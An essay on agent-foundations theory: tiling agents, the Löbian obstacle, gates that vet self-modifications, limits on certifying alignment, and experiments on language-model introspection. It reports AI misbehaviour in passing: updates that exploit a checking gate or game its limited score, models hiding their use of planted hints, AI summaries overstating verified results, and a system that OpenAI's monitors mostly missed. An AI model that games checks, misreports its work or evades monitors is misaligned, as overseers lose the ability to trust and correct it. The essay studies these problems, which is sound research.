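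Another option is to prevent the agent from modifying the proof checker. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators* would prefer research that assumes such a "fixed meta level", a part of the system that never changes. The designers vouch for that part so the agent doesn't have to, but the agent can never improve it.

### Descending trust

Line 2 of the derivation is available to a parent whose system is stronger than its successor's. Let T₀ be the system T. T₁ contains T₀ and, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and T₃ adds them about T₂. If T₀ is sound, so are the others. A parent that starts with T₃ can afford three generations:

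| Agent | Its system | Strongest system it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | T₃ | T₂ |
| Child | T₂ | T₁ |
| Grandchild | T₁ | T₀ |
| Great-grandchild | T₀ | None in the series |

Building the grandchild is one of the child's possible actions, and the child takes it only with a proof in T₂ that it leads to G. The parent trusts T₂, so it trusts this decision as it does the child's others, without having to examine the grandchild.

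The drawback is that each generation can prove less than the one before, although a successor is usually meant to be more capable. The great-grandchild can still operate the gates, but it cannot approve even a copy of itself. Starting at a higher level only delays this. A program that rewrites itself once a day would use up a thousand levels in less than three years.

### Parametric polymorphism

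Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a way for all the agents to use the same system, which they call parametric polymorphism. It leaves the level of trust as an unknown. In a simple version, the designer adds to T a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, without specifying which. The designer also adds this axiom for every sentence φ, where □ now refers to proofs in the enlarged system:

> κ > 0 → (□φ → φ with κ − 1 in place of κ)

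The goal also changes, so an agent now takes an action only if it can prove that the action keeps the valley dry for the next κ days. Suppose the parent knows that the valley will stay dry today and is considering handing over to a copy tomorrow.

1. If κ = 0, there are no days to protect, so the handover is safe for κ days.
2. If κ > 0, the copy will act tomorrow only on a proof that its action keeps the valley dry for κ days from then. By the axiom, the action does so for at least κ − 1 days.
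3. Today and those κ − 1 days make κ days, so the handover is again safe for κ days.

The parent can therefore approve the copy, the copy can approve another, and so on without end. Someone outside the system can draw the stronger conclusion that, if T is sound, the agents' theorems hold for every κ and the valley never floods. The new axioms are vacuously true for κ = 0, and if every theorem is true for one value of κ, the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true for the next.

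The agent cannot reach that conclusion because its axioms allow κ to be 0, so the argument does not give it a proof that the valley will stay dry under its successors for even ten days. According to a reply in the comments on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this kind never finds out anything about κ and can always approve the next one. The reply was to a reader who supposed that the chain must end when some agent finds out that κ is too small. The chain has no last agent, but each agent gets a weaker guarantee than its designer wanted.

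These agents are also satisficers: they accept any action that provably meets the goal and do not look for the best one. So the gate program would approve a successor that keeps the reservoir permanently empty. The same discussion mentions "meliorizers", which improve on some fallback policy, as the next kind of agent that can provably tile, and treats full maximisation as untenable.

### The procrastination paradox

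Trust causes a different problem when agents have to get something done, rather than just avoid something at every step, as in keeping a valley dry. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that a naive approach can let an agent put off an important task forever.

In one thought experiment, an endless series of agents has a button that at least one of them must press, with no deadline. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Suppose also that each agent can assume that whatever a later agent has proved is true, which is the kind of trust the Löbian obstacle rules out. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have a proof that someone after it will. Because the first agent trusts that proof, it concludes that a later agent will press the button in either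 case, and leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way about its successor, so nobody ever presses the button.

The assumption of trust causes the problem, because agents that use plain PA do press the button. To prove that a later agent will press it, PA would have to prove that the later agent finds no proof, and PA never proves that a sentence has no proof. So an agent that uses plain PA cannot approve a harmless rewrite, while an agent with unrestricted trust can justify never acting. Fallenstein and Soares find both failures in the same formal model.

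The two earlier remedies avoid the paradox. If the first agent uses T₃, the second T₂, the third T₁ and all the rest T₀, the first three leave the button to their successors. The fourth cannot prove that any later agent will press the button, so it presses it itself. Under the other remedy, an agent must ensure that someone presses the button within κ days. It presses the button at once, because κ might be 0 and it cannot prove that anyone else will press it in time.

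Discounting also works. If a press on day n is worth 0.9ⁿ, waiting a day loses a tenth of the value, so the first agent presses the button. But at that rate the distant future counts for almost nothing, so a civilisation that flourished for a thousand days and then perished would score nearly as high as one that lasted forever.

### Probabilistic reflection

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a logic in which an agent can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Their reflection principle is

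> If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent can provably assign probabilities so that, whenever its probability for any sentence lies strictly between any two fractions, it is certain that it does. For example, such an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.7 is certain that it gives rain a probability between 0.69 and 0.71.

The inequalities have to be strict. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H equivalent to "my probability for H is less than 1". If P(H) were less than 1, the principle would make the agent certain of that, and so certain of H. But then P(H) would be 1, a contradiction. Hence P(H) is 1, and H is false. The agent is certain of a false statement about itself, but it is also certain that P(H) is above 0.999, above 0.999999, and so on, so its error is smaller than any positive fraction.

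That limitation seems small for a logic that escapes the liar paradox, but the logic has two larger ones. No feasible computation produces its probabilities. Fallenstein also showed in 2014 that a version of the procrastination paradox still arises in this logic, so an agent can be certain that a later agent will press the button when none does.

### The self-trust theorem

Logical inductors can be computed in principle, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved a self-trust theorem for them. Roughly, conditional on its probability for φ being above 80% on some later day, a logical inductor today gives φ a probability of at least about 80%. It does this without calculating the later probability, as Vingean reflection requires.

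The traders enforce it. Suppose the sentence "the price of φ will be above 80 cents a year from now" costs 50 cents today. Then "φ is true, and its price will be above 80 cents" should cost at least 40 cents. If it costs 30, a trader can buy one share in it and sell 0.8 of a share in the other sentence for 40 cents, keeping 10. If the price of φ does not rise above 80 cents, both sentences are false and the trader owes nothing. If it does, the trader owes 80 cents but holds what amounts to a share in φ, which it can sell for more than that. A market that kept making this mistake would lose money without limit. (The exact theorem blurs the threshold of 80 cents.)

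Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, this one holds only in the limit. It covers an inductor's trust in its own later prices as the same algorithm keeps running, but not trust in a successor with different code or in a later self's choice of action.

### Trust between the stages of one agent

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust in terms of actions. One stage of an agent trusts a later stage if, given the opportunity to modify the later stage, the earlier one does not prefer to. The agent does not have to prove that its successor is safe.

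Most decision theories fail this test. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses once it has seen heads, because paying is then a pure loss. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying on heads has an expected value of (100 − 10)/2 = $45, so the agent would rewrite itself to pay if it could.

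An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays anyway, because paying was the better policy before the toss. Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for two versions of UDT. They assume the world is fair, meaning that the agent's utility depends on what it does, not on how its code produces that action.

In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation. A policy that involves self-modification is never better than behaving the same way without it, so the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. The proof takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the initial calculation settles every later choice, so no stage has to trust another.

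UDT 1.0 makes one decision at a time, which is more realistic but can leave the agent's decisions poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice. It knows which try it is on but has no memory of the other. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other try, the expected payoff is $4 for red and $2 for green, so it presses red. This agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

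The most interesting theorem in *Understanding Trust* sets such coordination problems aside by assumption. The agent knows that its later decisions will come from the UDT 1.0 rule but does not know what they will be. Under five assumptions, it never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. Two of the assumptions carry most of the cost:

- A self-modification changes only one decision and cannot force further modifications. Real changes to a program's code can affect every later decision.
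- The agent values "whatever my rule picks" at least as highly as the best specific choice it could name. This is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found the move.

Demski and colleagues concede that the latter is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* treats it as a hidden assumption of logical omniscience and relaxes it. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, no self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. The agent's reasons to rewrite itself therefore fade if ε shrinks to zero for all possible modifications together as the agent learns. The argument does not guarantee that ε will shrink in this way.

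According to *Understanding trust project update*, Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. In its model, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as with a program running on ordinary hardware.

Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling, writing in *Seeking collaborators* that probabilistic results can be strong enough with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". *What comes with cheap math* describes a newer project with Anson Berns that goes beyond the self-trust theorem to study when one logical inductor should trust another. They did most of the work with Anthropic's model Claude, which also checked the results in Lean. Demski reports that this method several times revealed large gaps between a summary's claims and what Lean had verified. The project's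 mathematical model also leaves out much that matters for decisions. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it omits self-fulfilling predictions. Moving to probabilities has made the Löbian obstacle less central, but no theorem yet covers realistic rewrites and smarter successors.

### The limits of checking improvements

Instead of relying on self-trust, a designer could have a separate program, a gate, test each proposed update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other update.

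Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be the current program, which prints 0 and so scores 0. Now someone proposes to replace it with a program q that works like this:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, print 0. If the gate rejects, print 1.

Like a quine, q can refer to its own code. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is a real improvement. The gate always halts, so q does too. The gate is therefore wrong in either case.

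The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that one program can score higher than another. This is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a fixed p their theorem nearly restates Rice's. But their proof produces a specific update that exploits the gate, and they extend the result to a task that looks easier.

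In that task, a searcher reads a list of proposals and must return an improvement if the list contains one. Even if the searcher can inspect the code of the program that writes the list, the list can consist of copies of p and a single program that prints 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise. Moser and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean.

Random or secret gates have the same limit. If a gate that tosses coins erred at most a third of the time on every update, a deterministic program could go through every sequence of tosses, take the majority verdict and be right about every update, which no deterministic program can do. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop an adversary from building q, but q still exists.

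A gate that rules out bad updates may also reject good ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones. To prove that program q improves on program p, it has to prove that p scores 0, which may require proving that p runs for ever. Although a program can list every update that has a proof, no program can list every improvement. A Gödel machine also faces the Löbian obstacle if the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new version will later find in the same proof system.

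Both guarantees hold again if the designer limits the test. The gate runs each program for at most a fixed number of steps and tests a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each. It can then run them all and return one that beats the current program within the step limit, if there is one. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes longer than the step limit, so q scores 0.

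But these guarantees concern only the limited score. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that raises it every time while the true score, which counts correct answers however long they take, falls. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
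| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one answer and ruins another that was too slow for the gate to detect. This happens even though nobody is trying to fool the gate and no program refers to itself. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test periodically with a larger limit, which would expose the loss. How fast the true score can fall if the proposals adapt to the schedule of these tests is an open question.

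Wang, Piękos and colleagues report a related gap in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which studies coding agents that edit their own code. An agent's score on a programming benchmark can be a poor guide to how much it can further improve itself. More time on the benchmark would not necessarily close this gap, because the agent's potential to improve depends on versions of it that do not exist yet.

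## Judging what this means for giving AI systems the intended goals

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Most of the agents described so far had the intended goal from the start, because a designer wrote it into their programs. They still took $5 instead of $10, refused to cross a safe bridge, or could not approve a copy of themselves. Three separate claims about alignment come out of this work:

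- An agent with the right goal can act wrongly because it misjudges actions it will not take.
- A goal may not survive when an agent changes itself or builds other agents.
- People may be unable to prove that a system has the intended goal.

Evidence for one claim does not support the others. For example, the agent in the 5-and-10 problem never changes itself, and anyone can read its goal in its code.

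### The right goal with the wrong method

Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what each action would lead to. An agent's target can therefore change while its preferences stay the same. Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory is about to meet a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before the copying, it sees that if it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will cooperate too, and it will get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it sees no reason to rewrite itself this way, because it now treats the copy's choice as fixed.

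Soares and Fallenstein use a variant of their computer virus story to question whether an intelligent agent would repair such a fault itself. In this version, the researcher has only the trading program's original code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the program gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

The program should accept the rewrite. The researcher could then predict from the original code that the program would change itself and refuse to pay, so the researcher would not release the virus. But a program that follows causal decision theory treats the researcher's prediction as independent of what it does now. It therefore calculates that the rewrite would leave the risk of blackmail unchanged, but that if it were blackmailed, it would lose $150 million instead of paying $100 million. If it is sure that the copy of it that the researcher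 simulates will reject the rewrite, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody could build this agent, because it knows everything about its world. They argue that a practical system that approximates its reasoning would make similar mistakes. The story shows that good preferences and great intelligence don't necessarily correct a bad way of comparing actions, but it doesn't establish whether any real system reasons like this.

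An agent's goal can also be lost when it creates a helper with a different goal. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world and sets up a helper whose only goal is to make money. The helper may suggest plans that look profitable and harmless but would destroy the world to make more money. An agent can also create such a helper by accident, because a search through a large enough space of programs may turn up one that pursues a goal of its own. Solving the Löbian obstacle would not fix this problem, because that obstacle can arise even when the successor has exactly the right goal and the parent merely can't prove it.

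### The case for studying ideal agents

Soares and Fallenstein start from the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that oscillates. In a simulation the algorithm would have produced one, but on real hardware it produced a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A system smarter than its designers may find options they never tested or imagined, so Soares and Fallenstein want a theoretical reason to expect that it will choose well.

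That requires a definition of choosing well. They ask for a procedure that can identify an agent's best action from a description of the agent and any environment it is in. No computer would have to run it. They argue that people who can't define the best decision even in theory are probably not ready to build systems that look for it in practice.

They also consider what to do if the problem turns out to be too hard. Designers could ask the system to work out which decision theory people would choose if they had more time to think. But the designers would have to trust the system's decisions while it worked on the answer, and current theory may not justify even that much trust.

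Demski and Garrabrant compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist arguing with a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody would run the theorist's model. The theorist replies that the model is meant for understanding something that also matters in programs people do run. AIXI gives them this kind of understanding for an agent outside its world, and they want the same for an agent inside it.

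Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI worries that the usual concepts of agency stop working once the agent is part of its environment, and that developers who build powerful systems with those concepts would have to rely on trial and error. Readers often take MIRI to expect that future AI systems will fail in the ways its puzzles describe. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) denies this, and adds that its author is certainly not imagining AI systems written in formal logic.

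According to MIRI, ordinary progress in AI might not supply better concepts, since evolution didn't rely on them to produce human brains. The comparison also supports the opposing view, because if people act sensibly without a theory of counterfactuals, a trained system might too.

### The case against, and the replies

*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who used it in September 2018 to name an assumption behind this work. The page explains the idea with two examples from science. Momentum has an exact definition, mass times velocity, from which physicists derive precise predictions. Biological fitness matters just as much in its own field, but nobody can write down an equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and its surroundings.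 Ngo doubted that intelligence is like momentum. If it is more like fitness, there may be no ideal decision theory to find.

The dispute came up again in the replies to Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025). One reply quotes an older exchange in which a defender of the theoretical approach compared it to the early belief that planets move in circles. That belief was wrong, but it was closer to the truth than expecting no mathematical rule at all. Ngo answered that planets are a special case, because their motion is easy to formalise and nobody can experiment on them. He argued that people learn more about what makes a start-up succeed by trying things than by writing elegant equations.

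Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would help, since the powerful agents that the theory is about do not exist yet. A commenter objected that people and AI models already exist, and that anyone can test the models cheaply. They argued that if the theory does not apply to either because they are too messy, it probably won't apply to the first powerful AI systems, which will be messy too. They also warned that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that became useful and forget the rest.

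Another commenter replied that abstract thought gave us relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and that most experiments lead nowhere either. The critic answered that scientists accepted such theories only after checking them against observations. I think the critic is right. Turing needed no experiment to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts, but experience with real machines shows that the theorem matters to programmers.

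Demski replies to Ngo that the research does not need intelligence to be as exact a concept as momentum. Biologists were right to want a theory of evolution, even though it gives them no formula for an animal's fitness. Ngo has since moved close to the view that the 2018 essay criticised. That leaves the objection about testing, which does not depend on how exact the theory is.

A narrower objection is that proof search is a bad way to choose actions. A commenter on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* concluded that "do whatever you can prove is better" is a poor rule for an agent that can reason about its own code, because finding a proof can make its conclusion true. Designers can avoid this rule. MIRI notes that the agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on successors uses proofs but avoids the 5-and-10 problem, because it considers only what follows from the action it actually takes.

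Such an agent accepts any action that provably meets its goal, which may not be the best one. To find the best action, it would have to work out what the other actions lead to, and the problem would return. In the comments on *Decision Theory* by abramdemski and Garrabrant, a reader suggested that an agent could work out from its own code that it takes the $10 and stop there. Vladimir Nesov replied that the agent has no use for this result unless it can affect the decision. An agent can therefore avoid proof search, but if it looks for the best action, it still has to consider actions it won't take.

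The most serious objection is that developers train today's leading systems on data rather than programming them to choose by proof. These systems compute their outputs from billions of learned numbers. No step in that computation turns a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing" into a choice, so the argument from Löb's theorem does not apply.

Defenders of the theory can reply that learning also has trouble with counterfactuals. An agent that explores at random can learn the wrong lesson if others respond differently to its random actions than to its habits. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applying to be a security guard may learn that stealing is worthwhile if its random thefts go unpunished, although no employer who could read its code would hire a habitual thief. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also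 gives Newcomb's problem to agents that learn from rewards, and argues that causal and evidential decision theory both misdescribe the problem's causal structure.

The story of the helper that wants money fits trained systems even better. Training is a search through a very large space of possible programs, and Demski and Garrabrant expect unintended goals to appear in that kind of search. That part of their work uses neither Löb's theorem nor logical omniscience. So the objection about training succeeds against the 5-and-10 argument as a prediction about current systems, but not against the whole research programme.

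### Whether trained models can predict themselves

Some experiments on language models are now relevant to these questions. Self-knowledge caused much of the trouble for ideal agents, so it matters how much self-knowledge trained models have.

In the best-known test, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first one's answers from examples of its behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that the test is evidence of introspection only if a model predicts itself better than an equally informed outsider can. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second model did.

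Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports their argument that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage in self-prediction beyond this effect of similarity. The paper itself takes the view that models do have such an advantage, because each has access to the concepts it has learned, but that this does not show they are aware of how they reach their answers.

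*Can LLMs Introspect?* also reviews an experiment in which researchers trained two models to choose between options by giving randomly chosen weights to the options' attributes, as a buyer might weigh price against size. They then asked each model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlations between the reported weights and those that drove the choices were 0.54 and 0.50. For models without this training, which could not guess the weights from common sense, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

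The trained models therefore had information about their own choices that they could not have got from their earlier answers. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. Training may also have stored a fact such as "I care about price", which the model could retrieve without observing its decision.

Designing a fair test of introspection is difficult. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model writes a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judges which it was. Other models judge the same sentence from the same prompt. If they are just as accurate, the first model has probably only noticed that the sentence reads strangely.

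*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) contains a task similar to Isaac Levi's puzzle about predicting one's own choice. The model reads an ethical dilemma and must predict, without solving it, what probabilities it will give to two actions after reasoning step by step. An omniscient agent could not do this task as intended, because it would already know the result of the reasoning. A language model can read the dilemma without yet having thought it through.

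The least encouraging results concern how well models predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) treats models' self-descriptions as predictions of what they will do in other contexts. It finds that these descriptions are generic and no better in more capable models. However, Anthropic has reported that more capable models are better at detecting changes that researchers make to their internal activity.

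*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence that models have privileged access to themselves mixed. It adds that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time. In another study, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own word probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

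None of these models comes near the complete self-knowledge that made the 5-and-10 agent choose badly, but poor self-knowledge can also lead to bad choices. Self-AIXI stayed outside a room with a valuable button because it wrongly predicted that it would not press the button once inside. A model with only a generic idea of its own behaviour could likewise reject a good plan with several steps because it wrongly predicts that it won't carry out the later ones.

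### How trained models choose when the other player is similar

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that learning how similar the other player is can lead models to cooperate. One measure of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Two models answering at random would agree on about 34.1% of the questions.

Some questions ask for an attitude, such as whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself if the copy can't see its move. Others test understanding. In one, Alice is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and must decide whether to buy and wear a sleep mask. The mask could help a player who would take both boxes after seeing the money but only one if unable to see it.

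An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's should cooperate with a similar player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, such an agent cooperates when the chance that the other makes the same move is above 75%. Even a score of 80% agreement on a questionnaire would not settle what the agent should do, because that score is not the chance that both players make the same move in the game. The models might also cooperate because they learned from human writing that one should be loyal to one's own kind. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could vary the payoffs and see whether the models' threshold for cooperating changes as the calculation predicts.

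### Proving theorems and sharing a goal

Skill at proving theorems doesn't show that a model has the intended goal. Claude models wrote most of the Lean proofs about DupocBot and CupodBot, and Lean can check every line of such a proof. Developers have no comparable check for whether a model has the intended goal. Lean also doesn't check whether a summary of a proof is accurate. In the project on trust between logical inductors, which also relied on Claude, Demski several times found large gaps between a summary's claims and what Lean had verified. Such gaps can come from simple mistakes as well as from a wrong goal.

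These proofs do not test the self-reference results on the models that wrote them. To prove a theorem about programs that read their own code, a model does not have to examine its own program, predict its own choice or establish that its own reasoning is sound.

### Whether anyone can prove that a system is aligned

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what Astra was doing, which makes a proof of safe behaviour attractive. However, the main theorem of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states that no universal procedure for certifying the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AGI can reject every unsafe system and accept every safe one while always finishing in a reasonable time.

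The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The system can compute anything that a computer can, and any formal theory adequate to describe it includes PA.
- Safety depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code looks. Some programs are safe and some are not.
- The procedure must give the right verdict on every program it might receive.

If the inputs are unlimited, the result follows from Rice's theorem, which also limits any gate that checks updates. Real computers are finite, so Gumbau Mezquita also uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. It implies that no program can decide whether a property holds in *every* finite structure, and therefore on all possible finite hardware.

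Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search would settle the question for one fixed finite system, but the search may be hopelessly long. If a model reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits. Some safety properties are also so complex that probably no fast method can check them in the worst cases, though this isn't true of all cases.

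It is still possible to prove things about a particular program that was built to be checked. Suppose the program that controls a reservoir's gates has one second to calculate a setting by any method. A short final routine then replaces any setting outside a safe range with the nearest safe one, and uses a fixed safe setting if there is no result. PA can prove that the output is always in the safe range, even if nobody understands the calculation. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the designer needs one only for this program, and can choose a program that makes the proof easy.

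The practical choice is to give up completeness, as the Gödel machine does. A checker that requires a short proof of safety is fast, but it rejects some safe programs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach as proof-carrying code, where the system has to attach a proof before it acts, and treats the rejection of safe actions as its drawback. That drawback may be acceptable for a dangerous system.

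The paper makes the stronger claim that, even if we know a self-modifying system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next modification will keep it safe. If this is right, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could have a lasting safety certificate.

This stronger claim does not follow from the theorem offered for it. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a modification leaves its safety status, safe or unsafe, unchanged. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it halts on every input, and the modification makes it run for ever on every input except 0. The modified program is never safe, so if we know that the original was safe, we know that the modification changed its status. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the original was safe, but the stronger claim assumes that we already know this.

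A lasting certificate doesn't require the system to stop changing, either. One modification that satisfies the theorem's conditions adds 1 to every output, except that it turns any program that prints 0 on input 0 into one that never halts. If we start with a program that always prints 1, the first successor always prints 2, the next always prints 3, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, yet PA proves that every one of these programs halts on every input.

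For some other modifications the stronger claim is true. Suppose the new program runs for ever on every input from the first one on which the old program prints 0 onwards. To know whether the new program is safe, we must know whether the old one ever prints 0, and no algorithm can decide that for every program that always halts. A designer therefore has a reason to restrict which modifications a system may make. Gumbau Mezquita also recognises this option, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

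The paper's result about testing is more convincing. Suppose a checker tests a system on finitely many inputs at each stage and approves whenever the behaviour on all of them is correct. Then there is a series of programs that behave well on exactly the inputs the checker will test and badly on all the others, and the checker approves every one. Such a series need not arise in practice, but a perfect test record doesn't rule it out. The result covers only checkers that judge by behaviour. A proof about the code can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the proof about the reservoir's gates does.

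The designer wants to keep the valley dry, but that proof guarantees only that a number falls within a range. Whether staying in that range prevents flooding depends on the rain, the river and the state of the dam. A proof that a system has the intended goal would need a formal statement of the goal and of the world in which the system pursues it. Nobody has written such a statement for a general-purpose language model, and developers did not design these models to make such a proof easy.
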